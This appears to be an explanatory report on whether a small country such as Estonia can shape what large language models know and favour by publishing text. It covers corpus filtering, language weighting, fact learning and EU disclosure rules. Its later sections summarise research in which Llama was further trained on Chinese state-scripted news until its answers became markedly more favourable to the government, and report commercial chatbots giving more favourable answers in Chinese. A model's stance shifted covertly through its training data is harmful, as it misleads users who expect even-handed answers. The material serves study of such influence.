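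Finally, a program removes duplicates, and this step removes most Estonian text. Alumäe counts 25 billion Estonian words in the national corpus and international collections together, and 7.5 billion after filtering and the removal of duplicates. Sirts gives 20.8 billion words from web collections alone and 5.8 billion after cleaning. Both totals fall by around 70 per cent. Much of this reduction loses no content, because the international collections draw on the same web pages and include them several times.

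Removing near-duplicates from training data can discard the current version of a law. Suppose an act has 10,000 words and an amendment changes 50 of them, scattered through the text. A common method splits each version into overlapping runs of five words and compares the two sets. Each changed word alters five runs, so 250 runs in each version have no match in the other. The two versions then share about 9,750 of 10,250 distinct runs, or 95 per cent. With a typical cut-off of around 80 per cent, the program treats them as the same document and keeps only one, which may be the older version.

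Gazette publishers can reduce this risk by asking crawlers to skip superseded versions and putting the date in the text of the current version. They can also publish plain explanations in full sentences, which the C4 rule would not remove. These steps cost little compared with building a corpus, though nobody seems to have measured how much they help.

### How much weight the text gets

After filtering, the developer decides how often the model sees each language. TartuNLP counts 8.6 billion tokens in the Estonian National Corpus, or about two for each word. (Corpus linguists use "token" differently, for a whole word or punctuation mark.) Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. In a run of that size, one pass over the Estonian corpus makes up

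8.6 billion ÷ 15,000 billion ≈ 0.057 per cent

of the training. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, which would bring the share down to 0.024 per cent. Sirts offers a more vivid comparison: 15 trillion words would fill some 170 million novels, and at the present rate Estonia would need about 60,000 years to publish that many works.

Developers can raise a small language's share by repeating its text. A standard rule makes the share of language *i* proportional to its size *n* raised to a power *a*:

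share of *i* = *n*ᵢᵃ ÷ (*n*₁ᵃ + *n*₂ᵃ + … )

With *a* = 1, every language gets its natural share, and with *a* = 0, all languages get an equal share. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, used 0.3 for Meta's XLM-R, an early model that covered 100 languages.

A toy case has just two languages, with 15 trillion tokens of English and the 8.6 billion of Estonian, and a training run of 15 trillion tokens. For *a* = 0.5, the square root of 8.6 ÷ 15,000 is about 0.024, so Estonian makes up 0.024 ÷ 1.024, or 2.3 per cent, of the run. That is 41 times its natural share, and since there is no more Estonian text, the model has to train on the same text about 41 times.

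Training on the same text again helps less each time. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models on varying amounts of repeated text. Up to about four passes, repeated text was almost as good as new text, and after that its value fell quickly. By their fitted formula, *R* repetitions after the first pass are worth 15.4 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15.4)) passes over new text. The last column of the table applies this formula to the toy case.

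| Exponent *a* | Estonian share | Passes over the corpus | Worth in passes over new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.81 | 0.23% | 4 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.54% | 9 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 41 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 9.6% | 168 | 16 |

Going from 41 passes to 168 would use over a trillion more training tokens and gain almost nothing. The last column is only a rough guide, because Muennighoff and colleagues repeated a model's whole training set, whereas here the model would see 41 copies of one small part among mostly fresh English. Repeating only a small part could be better or worse. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* and found that showing a model 0.1 per cent of its data 100 times could make it perform like one half its size. So even a developer that cares about Estonian has a reason to stop early.

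With four passes, which seems a more realistic ceiling, the corpus makes up 0.23 per cent of the training tokens. The toy case overstates Estonian's share because a real run would also boost dozens of other small languages, which would compete for the same space, but it also understates that share because developers have Estonian text from other sources. Sirts' ten billion words would be about 20 billion tokens, or 0.13 per cent in one pass.

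The rule also determines what a government gains by publishing more. If Estonia doubled its corpus in the toy case with *a* = 0.5, its share would rise by a factor of only 1.4, from 2.3 to 3.3 per cent. The gain would be mostly in variety, because the model would train on twice as much text, with 29 passes instead of 41. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different rule that spreads training evenly across languages but caps the number of passes over each. For a language that has hit the cap, doubling the text doubles its share. Google reported using a method inspired by UniMax for its open-weight Gemma 3. An outside government usually can't tell which rule a developer applies.

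Estonia is still expanding its corpus, which grew from under 0.6 billion words in 2013 to 3.8 billion in 2023 (Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik) and had reached 8 billion by November 2025, towards a target of 15 billion (Aedmaa and Uiboaed). The sources include public-sector text and a cleaned version of Common Crawl, according to the institute's own poster on the 2025 edition (EKI 2025). At the target size, one pass through the corpus would make up about 0.2 per cent of a 15-trillion-token training run, although developers can already get the Common Crawl text themselves.

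*Improving Estonian Language Capabilities in Open LLMs* (Sirts) reports, as one lesson from the Estonian adaptation project, that a smaller amount of varied, good text helps more than a large amount of similar text. This favours publishing novels and journalism over more standard-form court orders. The project also shows how much a corpus's weight depends on who sets the training mixture. It went through its Estonian corpus only once, but the whole training run was about 36 billion tokens, so Estonian made up 24 per cent of it. In a run the size of Llama 3's, a single pass through the same corpus would make up a share about 420 times smaller.

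### What a government can check

The EU's AI Act gives governments and the public some information about training data by requiring developers to publish a summary of the content used to train general-purpose models released in the EU. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The European Commission issued a template in July 2025 that sets out the minimum a summary must include, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

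The template uses broad categories. A developer reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three bands, and the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. It has to describe the languages in general terms but doesn't have to give a token count for each. It must name a public dataset only if that dataset makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of the same type, such as text, that it used. At 8.6 billion tokens, the Estonian corpus would pass that threshold only if the developer had used less than about 290 billion tokens of public text datasets. A frontier developer could therefore train on the entire corpus and comply without mentioning it.

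Web pages are easier to trace. Large developers must list the top 10 per cent of the domains they took content from, ranked by amount. A big site such as the state gazette could well appear there. Its listing would prove that a crawler had copied pages from it, but not that the Family Benefits Act was kept after filtering. The summaries for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra describe how Anthropic and OpenAI collect or clean text in general, so they help little in working out how much weight Estonian law received.

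A government can partly check for itself whether its text reached the training data. Its server logs record visits from crawlers that identify themselves, and anyone can search Common Crawl's index for a web address. Asking a model to complete distinctive phrases may reveal text it has memorised. For the few models whose makers publish all their training data, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo, researchers can search that data for the act.

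Estonia needs to know how many Estonian tokens remain after each filter and how many times the model trains on them. For a frontier model, only the developer could supply these figures, and no rule obliges it to. A government could ask for them in exchange for text that isn't yet public. It cannot attach that condition to a corpus it has already released under CC BY, because it cannot withdraw that licence from anyone who keeps to its terms.

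## How much text does it take to change what a model knows?

A corpus that makes up a fraction of a per cent of the training data can still teach a model facts, because any single fact takes up far less than that. How much the model learns depends on how many documents state each fact and how much their wording varies.

### Frequency and wording

Each time a model trains on a sentence about Dante's birthplace, it becomes only slightly more likely to complete such a sentence with "Florence". Training on other text can weaken that association, so models are bad at learning facts that rarely appear in their training data.

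*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how much worse models do on facts that appear in few training documents. For each of thousands of quiz questions, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of the questions correctly when ten documents mentioned the pair and more than 55 per cent when 10,000 did, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. If the same rate held for an Estonian benefit that ten web pages describe, an eleventh page would add less than half a point.

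People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, since the model had barely learned those facts even with the documents.

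Repeating a fact in the same words is not enough to make a model able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, wrote a six-sentence biography of each and trained small models on these texts alone. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The next instalment of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that models trained on one biography per person answered 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly, although they could reproduce the biographies. When each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose above 96 per cent.

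The models' internal activity suggests why. A model trained on varied texts links the birthplace to the person's name. A model trained on a single text links the birthplace to the whole sequence of words before it, which a question doesn't repeat.

Five versions is far fewer than 10,000 documents, but these models had nothing else to learn. In a frontier training run, five pages would be mixed in with trillions of tokens, so the model needs to see a fact repeatedly and in varied forms to learn it.

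Varied wording also helped in newer studies. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), which used Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, repeating one statement could teach the model to recite a new fact but not necessarily to apply it. Training eight times as long didn't help, but 24 differently worded examples narrowed the gap between reciting and applying the fact. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on facts about companies and found that the benefit of extra paraphrases began to level off at about three.

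A statute is close to the worst kind of text for teaching a model a rule, because it states each rule once, in one wording, and duplicate filters remove the extra copies. A model might be able to continue a section of the Family Benefits Act from its opening words and still fail to answer the Estonian mother's question, which contains none of those words. Ministry guidance, court decisions, newspaper explainers and a trade union's advice page would each describe the 475 days differently, often alongside the circumstances in which people ask about them.

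A model is also more likely to repeat old law, such as the benefit ceiling that applied before 2026, because explanations of the old rule at first heavily outnumber explanations of the new one. A government can publish new explanations and correct its own old pages, but it can't correct pages published by others.

### Newspapers and novels in Norway

Norway ran an unusually thorough test of which training texts help a language model. In 2023, rights holders demanded compensation for the use of their works in AI training, and the government asked the National Library of Norway to find out what those works contributed, according to the library's *The Mímir Project* (2024). *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

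The project trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each. Its two main collections of text were mostly in Norwegian and related languages. One held 40 billion words and left out publishers' protected books and most of their newspapers. The other added those works, for a total of 82 billion words. The project trained four core models on one collection or the other, either from scratch or starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. All four received the same amount of training. Nine more models were made by taking the from-scratch model trained without the protected works and training it further, each time on one selection of those works. The last four were instruction-tuned versions of the core models. The project tested all 17 on 28 tasks.

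| Protected text added | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| All of it, from the start | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books written in Norwegian and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Adding 9 billion words of newspaper text alone produced almost as much gain as adding 42 billion words. A government with limited money and goodwill therefore has a reason to approach newspapers before novelists.

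The evidence against fiction is weaker than it looks, partly because the training runs repeated some texts more than others. To give every selection the same amount of training, the project went through the fiction more than five times but the newspapers only about twice, so repetition may explain part of the difference. Fiction also made the models' writing more varied, though it lowered their scores for grammar and punctuation. The library calls this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate known for novels with almost no full stops. Most of the tests covered tasks such as translation, summarising and recognising the tone of a review, which measure little of what a model might gain from literature.

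A frontier developer already has an enormous amount of other text, so its models are closer to the ones that started from Mistral. Protected works made very little difference to those models, and the one trained without them ranked first on world knowledge. Sigma2's *Mímir* (2025), a summary by the organisation that supplied the computing, nevertheless lists factual accuracy among the main gains, which fits the models trained from scratch better than the ones built on Mistral.

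De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. Extra text may bring diminishing returns once a model has trained on enough of it, or Mistral may already have trained on similar material. Mistral's makers don't publish their training data, so nobody outside the company can tell. Either would discourage a government that hopes to improve a foreign model with more text of the same general kind.

Some rights holders objected once they saw the results, and the project could not release the exact models it had trained without the protected works. It removed about a billion words of newspaper text to which it had previously held limited rights, then trained replacements. A billion words is a lot of journalism for a small country, but the full collection held 40 billion, and the replacements performed about as well on average.

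### An Estonian corpus in Llama

The Norwegian tasks were mainly about language, so they provide little evidence on whether text teaches a model national facts. *EstLLM* (Dorkin, Purason and colleagues, 2026), which adapted Llama 3.1 to Estonian, measured this more directly. The project continued pretraining the 8-billion-parameter version on a mixture of texts. About a quarter came from the Estonian National Corpus, and the rest was English, code, mathematics and worked instructions. Mixing in such familiar material, known as replay, protects against catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while it learns new ones.

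The project also trained a version on the Estonian corpus alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Estonian text only | Full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian trivia | 30.0 | 45.6 | 44.9 |
| Estonian national exams | 44.7 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Estonian grammar | 65.8 | 72.1 | 87.5 |
| Reading comprehension in Estonian | 67.0 | 67.0 | 77.2 |
| General knowledge in English | 64.9 | – | 62.7 |

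The trivia scores are the best evidence in this group that a national corpus can teach a model facts about a country. The Estonian text alone produced the whole gain, and adding English, code and mathematics did not raise the scores further. Grammar and reading improved much more with the full mixture, but that run was also longer, so the extra training may have mattered as much as the added material.

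The losses in English were small at first, about two points on general knowledge. In the finished chat model, the English mathematics score hardly changed, but the loss on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was larger. The best Estonian version scored 36.4 per cent on it in English, compared with 52.4 for Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. A developer that serves the whole world would have to weigh that kind of loss against better answers for 1.3 million Estonians, although it could avoid much of the loss by including the Estonian text in ordinary pretraining at a lower share.

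Training on the same text more than once made little difference. Trivia accuracy went from 44.9 per cent after one pass to 46.9 after two and 46.3 after three. In a blind comparison, Estonian-speaking students found no benefit from a second pass either.

More text of lower quality did no better. The Estonian part of FineWeb2, a public web collection, is almost twice the size of the national corpus. Training on it gave a slightly lower average, 61.3 per cent against 62.2. An even larger mix of web sources, with 19.1 billion tokens, gave 59.6. Dorkin and colleagues found many poor machine-translated websites in FineWeb2. The differences are small enough that another training run might change the ranking, but they are no reason to prefer volume alone.

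The same corpus improved Apertus less. Apertus is a Swiss open model of similar size that had trained on many more languages. It began with better average scores in Estonian than Llama and gained 4.4 points, while Llama gained 15.5 and overtook it. As in the Norwegian result with Mistral, text helps less when a model has already learned much of what it offers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Apertus also ended with the lower trivia score, 38.9 per cent, so it still had facts to learn.

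Even the adapted Llama got more than half of the trivia questions wrong, and no frontier developer would make Estonian close to a quarter of its training mixture.

### From 8 billion parameters to a trillion

The Norwegian and Estonian tests used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models, so the results may not carry over. A larger model might already have learned the facts in a national corpus, or might learn them from fewer examples.

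Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, provide a way to estimate the effect of size. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed and were relevant. As a stand-in for how often a topic appears in training data, they counted the published works about it. For 16 open-weight models, the following formula explained 60 per cent of the variation in scores:

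score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Putting numbers into the formula gives these scores:

| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
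| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

Going from 100 works to 1,000 adds 3 points for the small model and 11 for the large one, so tests on small models may understate how much a corpus could improve a large one, at least on subjects where the large one doesn't yet score well. The formula also implies that ten times as much text on a topic raises the score about as much as doubling the size of the model. A developer's next, larger model may therefore raise scores on facts about a small country more than anything the country publishes.

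Direct evidence also shows that larger models learn rarer things. The works that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. But large models still do worse on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on that topic.

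These results are correlations. The references were all in English, and nobody has tested whether the formula holds for rules about parental benefits. The formula is a rough guide to the direction of the effect.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) revises the older account of rare facts by separating whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall it. To test storage, the researchers gave models the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether the models could supply the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of 2,150 facts.

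Rare facts were harder to recall even when the model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, but could answer questions about only 63.3 per cent of those without reasoning first, compared with 84.6 per cent for the most-visited fifth. Reasoning first raised recall of the rare facts by 20 points. Models also did worse when a question reversed the order of the source. GPT-5 answered 82.9 per cent of questions in the original order and 74 per cent in reverse. A statute names a benefit and then sets out who qualifies, but a parent usually asks in the reverse order, starting from her own circumstances.

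If a frontier model has already stored a fact, another copy of the same text is nearly useless. Explaining the fact in different ways might still help, because the gap between storage and recall closely resembles the one in Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, where varied wording let models answer questions about text they could otherwise only recite. It is uncertain how far this applies to national law. Wikipedia's facts are among the easiest for a model to store because developers favour Wikipedia, whereas a model that invents a Colombian legal provision may never have learned the real one.

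### Rewriting national text

If variety matters, a government or developer could create it by having a model rewrite each document several times, as developers already do. *Kimi K2* (2025) is the technical report on a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) explains that Moonshot rephrased factual text up to twice so that it could repeat the original less, which improved results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

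*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) extends the idea by having a model devise its own ways of studying a set of documents and then train on the material it produces. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on the relevant sources answered 66 per cent of a set of SimpleQA questions based on Wikipedia, about four times the score from ordinary fine-tuning. Meta then used the method to train a small Wikipedia expert on a trillion generated tokens, and this model beat models with hundreds of billions of parameters on factual questions. A small model can evidently learn many rare facts if someone generates enough text about them, but a trillion tokens is more than a hundred times the size of the Estonian corpus.

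Rewriting a national corpus would be affordable. *RePro* (2025) puts the computing time for rephrasing 72 billion tokens at 727 to 63,360 hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work, depending on the method. At the same rates, the Estonian corpus's 8.6 billion tokens would take about 90 to 7,600 hours, and renting the chip costs a few dollars an hour. The low figure comes from a very small model rephrasing English text, so Estonian would probably cost more. In the same study, rephrasing poor web text improved a 1-billion-parameter model more than using the same computing power to train it further on the original text.

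Alibaba has tested whether this works for culture. In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate web pages for quality and guess which country they came from. They kept good pages whose guessed country matched their language and, for some less common languages, added rephrased versions and question-answer pairs. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro break cultural themes into narrow topics, and generated multiple-choice questions from those topics. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model further on this material, with a budget of 10 billion tokens.

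Accuracy rose from 62.3 to 63.5 per cent on INCLUDE, a collection of regional exam questions in many languages, from 60.1 to 61.2 on an Indonesian exam test, and from 60.1 to 64.0 on a Turkish one. The gains are modest for a training mixture built for the purpose. All three tests are mostly or wholly multiple choice, as is much of the generated text, so part of the improvement may come from practice with the format.

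The method would also be harder to apply to a smaller jurisdiction. None of the 29 languages in the project has as few speakers as Estonian. A filter that matches country to language might throw out Russian-language pages about life in Estonia. A model that writes questions about a culture without source documents can't cover facts missing from its training data, so the generated questions for Estonia would need to start from Estonian documents.

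Jiang and colleagues' other tests show that developers can improve a model's command of a language without any local text. When they added translated questions and answers, most of them originally in English, to a larger training run, the model's reading comprehension score in Kazakh rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent. This is cheap for the developer, but the model learns Kazakh through subject matter from elsewhere.

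A state that paraphrases its own laws has to worry more about errors than a developer that paraphrases Wikipedia. Changing "may" to "must" changes what the law requires, and several paraphrases can repeat the same mistake. Officials could check several versions of the few hundred rules people ask about most, but they could hardly do this for a whole corpus. Publishing many unchecked versions could backfire, because developers have good reason to filter out pages like the machine-translated ones in FineWeb2.

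Answered questions may be the most valuable unpublished text that many public bodies hold. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers about half of their invented people into pretraining, the models correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. The Estonian project fine-tuned its model on some 46,000 questions that the public had sent to a language advice service, along with professional linguists' replies. The owner allowed that use but has not released the collection. A benefits office presumably has thousands of similar exchanges about parental leave, with the questions in parents' own words, and could publish them after removing personal details and outdated answers.

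## Can text alone change what a model favours?

A model that has learned Estonia's leave rules may still advise the mother as if she lived in the United States. To change that advice, published text would have to alter the model's default stance as well as its knowledge. The best evidence that text can do this comes from China, whose government scripts or selects part of the news its citizens read. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), uses six studies to trace that news from web pages into training data and then into American chatbots' answers.

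### State text in the training data

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department has newspapers print articles written by the government. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl, for passages from about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. They also searched it for passages from almost 199,000 articles on Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

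The search compared documents by their five-word sequences, much as a near-duplicate filter does, and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two assistants read a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86 per cent involved copying, and the other 95 per cent. The search matched 3.1 million of nearly 190 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, ranging from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

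CulturaX contains 41 times as many of these documents as Chinese Wikipedia pages, if the Wikipedia pages are identified by web address. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for the state's, the ratio fell to about 12. The lower figure is fairer because deduplication may remove a Wikipedia page and keep a copy from another site, which a count by web address would miss.

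Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company's, a machine manufacturer's and one for reading fiction. Most of the documents share only some passages with the official articles, which is probably partly why CulturaX's makers didn't remove them as duplicates. If a ministry in Tallinn posted the same press release on a hundred websites, deduplication would probably remove all but one copy. Sites across China's internet reuse official sentences inside other texts, and a democracy can't order its citizens to do that.

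One advantage of a small language is that the state needs far less text to reach the same share of it. By Alumäe's count, 7.5 billion Estonian words remain after cleaning, and 1.64 per cent of that is about 120 million words. The Institute of the Estonian Language could supply several times that amount. But nobody has tested whether a text's share of its own language matters more than its absolute amount. Because Estonian is such a small part of a frontier model's training, this could determine whether the added text changes what the model favours.

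### Finishing the state's sentences

CulturaX shows what text developers could have trained on. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their actual training data secret, so the researchers looked for traces of state text in the models themselves. Models memorise a small part of their training data, mostly text that appears repeatedly, and sometimes reproduce it.

The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished the state's articles from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, with the model set to choose the most likely continuation. They counted how many characters they had to add, delete or replace to turn the model's ending into the real one, and divided by the length of the longer ending. If the result was below 0.4, they treated the phrase as memorised. For example, if both endings have 20 characters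 and six need replacing, the result is 0.3, so the phrase counts as memorised.

Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state's phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. A stricter cut-off of 0.2 roughly halved the rates. For comparison, Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that an older model with 6 billion parameters could reproduce only about 1 per cent of its training data.

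Repetition in the training data is a better explanation than easy guessing for why models can complete official slogans. The researchers looked up how each ten-word opening continued in a sample of web pages. The state's openings had more varied endings than the ordinary ones, which should make them harder to guess.

Newer models complete more of the phrases, but their rates aren't strictly comparable with those of older models. The researchers gave the newer models different instructions and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website.

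Estonia could run this test on its own corpus by comparing how often the model completes distinctive sentences from the corpus and similar sentences that appeared only after its training ended. If the model completed clearly more of the older ones, it had probably trained on them or on copies of them. A low score would prove little, because a model can train on a sentence without being able to recite it. The researchers chose the Chinese phrases partly because they recur, whereas most sentences in a novel or a court judgment appear once.

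### What 6,400 articles did to Llama

A model can memorise a slogan without favouring the view it expresses. To test whether state text changes a model's answers, the researchers further pretrained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, on Chinese text. Llama 2 had previously seen very little Chinese, and so very little Chinese state media.

The researchers trained three copies of Llama. The first received news scripted by the Chinese government. The second received unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The third received general Chinese web pages, from which the researchers had removed anything resembling state text. They then gave all three copies the same fine-tuning, mostly in English, to turn them into assistants. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each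 copy's answer with that of a Llama that had received only the fine-tuning, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no change. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so this took no more than about 3.3 million tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the Estonian National Corpus. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. After 64,000 examples, the models differed like this on one of the questions, which the researchers asked in Chinese:

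| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a hybrid that separates party and government |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The models' answers sometimes differ less. When the researchers asked whether local elections in China are fair, all four models answered that they are, though the one without extra training added "to a certain extent" and the one trained on unscripted news listed several problems. The 80 per cent figure also does not measure the size of a change, because a slightly more favourable answer counts as much as a reversal. When GPT-4o rated each answer separately instead of comparing two, scripted news still had the largest effect.

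This is evidence that text can change a model's default stance. The retrained model's own answers changed to match the claims in Chinese newspapers, when it could have learned what the newspapers claim without changing its answers. But it was trained on text that makes claims directly, and an opinion survey that only reports what Estonians approve of might not have the same effect.

The experiment can't show why scripted news had a stronger effect than the rest. Scripted articles repeat fixed phrases, but they may also be more flattering to the government, and either could explain the difference. If flattery explains most of it, a small state would gain little from standardising the wording of neutral information.

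There are also good reasons to doubt that a commercial model would react as strongly. One of the paper's referees objected that commercial developers mix state text with neutral and critical writing, whereas this model was trained on almost nothing else. The authors replied that state text makes up a large part of what CulturaX contains on leaders and institutions, and that their model was fine-tuned afterwards. But they accept that recent training material tends to have more influence than older material, and the news articles came last in their model's pretraining. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers, they therefore advise interpreting the result cautiously.

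A repeat with the newer Llama 3.1 gave similar results. Fine-tuning the Llama 2 models in Chinese instead of English weakened the effect, an early sign that post-training matters.

For now, the experiment is more encouraging for a government that trains its own model than for one that publishes text, because whoever runs the training decides which text the model is trained on last. With that control, a few million tokens might be enough to change what the model favours.

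### The effect stays mostly in one language

The retrained Llama's answers became more favourable to China, most of all when the researchers questioned it in simplified Chinese, the script of the articles. The effect was also strong in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and somewhat weaker in Korean. Of these three, traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese and Korean the fewest. English answers shifted less, and answers about other countries hardly changed.

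This pattern isn't inevitable, because a model uses many of the same parameters for every language, so what it learns in one could in principle appear in all of them. But Waight and colleagues point to research suggesting that some parameters matter mainly for particular groups of languages, and that a model answers more consistently across languages that share more vocabulary.

If commercial models learned from Chinese state text, they should speak more favourably of China in Chinese than in English. The researchers tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and asked nine assistants which answer was more positive. On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close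 to chance.

AI judges then compared answers from four models to a larger set of questions. On questions about China, the Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. AI judges can be biased, but correcting the results with a sample of human judgements changed them little. Some of this effect extended to answers about Russia and North Korea, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

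The same gap appeared with questions from real people. The researchers took 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In every model they tested, the answers were more favourable in Chinese. Few users will notice, since the researchers estimate that only about 1.7 per cent of WildChat's Chinese conversations concern Chinese politics. Nearly half of those were writing requests, such as for a school essay, so some of the slant may reach other readers.

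These findings do not prove that state media caused the gap in commercial models. Freely written Chinese text may also be more favourable to China than English text, and general web pages did move Llama in that direction. A model might also adapt its answer to the views a Chinese speaker is likely to hold. The state's text remains a plausible part of the explanation because the models have evidently memorised some of it and it had the strongest effect in the Llama experiment.

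A developer still has far more influence than a publisher. In another comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered 99 per cent of the questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did.

The language effect may also be limited to subjects that one side has written a lot about. When Negru and colleagues asked American and Chinese models about ordinary debating topics such as unpaid internships, switching between English and Chinese made little difference. The two studies used different methods, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a large amount of text can change how a model describes the Communist Party in Chinese without giving it Chinese views on work or family. The Estonian mother's question is much closer to the debating topics.

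Fortune (2026) contrasts the findings with the 94 per cent that Anthropic reported for Claude on its own test of political even-handedness. Both results can be right, because a model may treat opposing sides equally in one language and still describe the same government differently in another. An even-handedness test has to compare answers across languages to detect this difference.

For a small state, an effect tied to one language would reach people who use that language and miss most others. An Estonian who asks about parental leave in Estonian might get a better answer, but a Finnish employer who asks in English would notice little difference, as would the many Estonians who use chatbots in English. Waight and colleagues add that developers could close the gap between languages by fine-tuning or by translating every question internally. Translation into English might remove any advantage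 Estonia's text had gained.

### Thirty-seven countries

China is an extreme case, so the last of the six studies looks for the same pattern elsewhere. It covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of its language's speakers. The researchers asked each of four models about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English. An AI judge decided which answer was more favourable to the country, its institutions or its leaders. The researchers then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, in which Reporters Without Borders scores each country from 0 to 100.

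The models favoured those in power more when answering in the national language of a country with a less free press. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed almost no difference between languages, while the two GPT models were, if anything, slightly less favourable in the national language than in English.

Four small European countries fall at different points on this scale:

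| | Press freedom group | Index score | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Good | 85 or more | Estonian |
| Denmark | Good | 85 or more | Danish |
| Iceland | Satisfactory | 70 to 85 | Icelandic |
| Malta | Problematic | 55 to 70 | Maltese |

Estonia and Denmark are therefore in the group where the national language gives governments no advantage. Iceland is one step below. Malta is in the large middle group with Japan and Poland, where the trend predicts somewhat more favourable answers. The groups are more reliable than any one country's score, which has a margin of error of about eight points either way with 134 questions.

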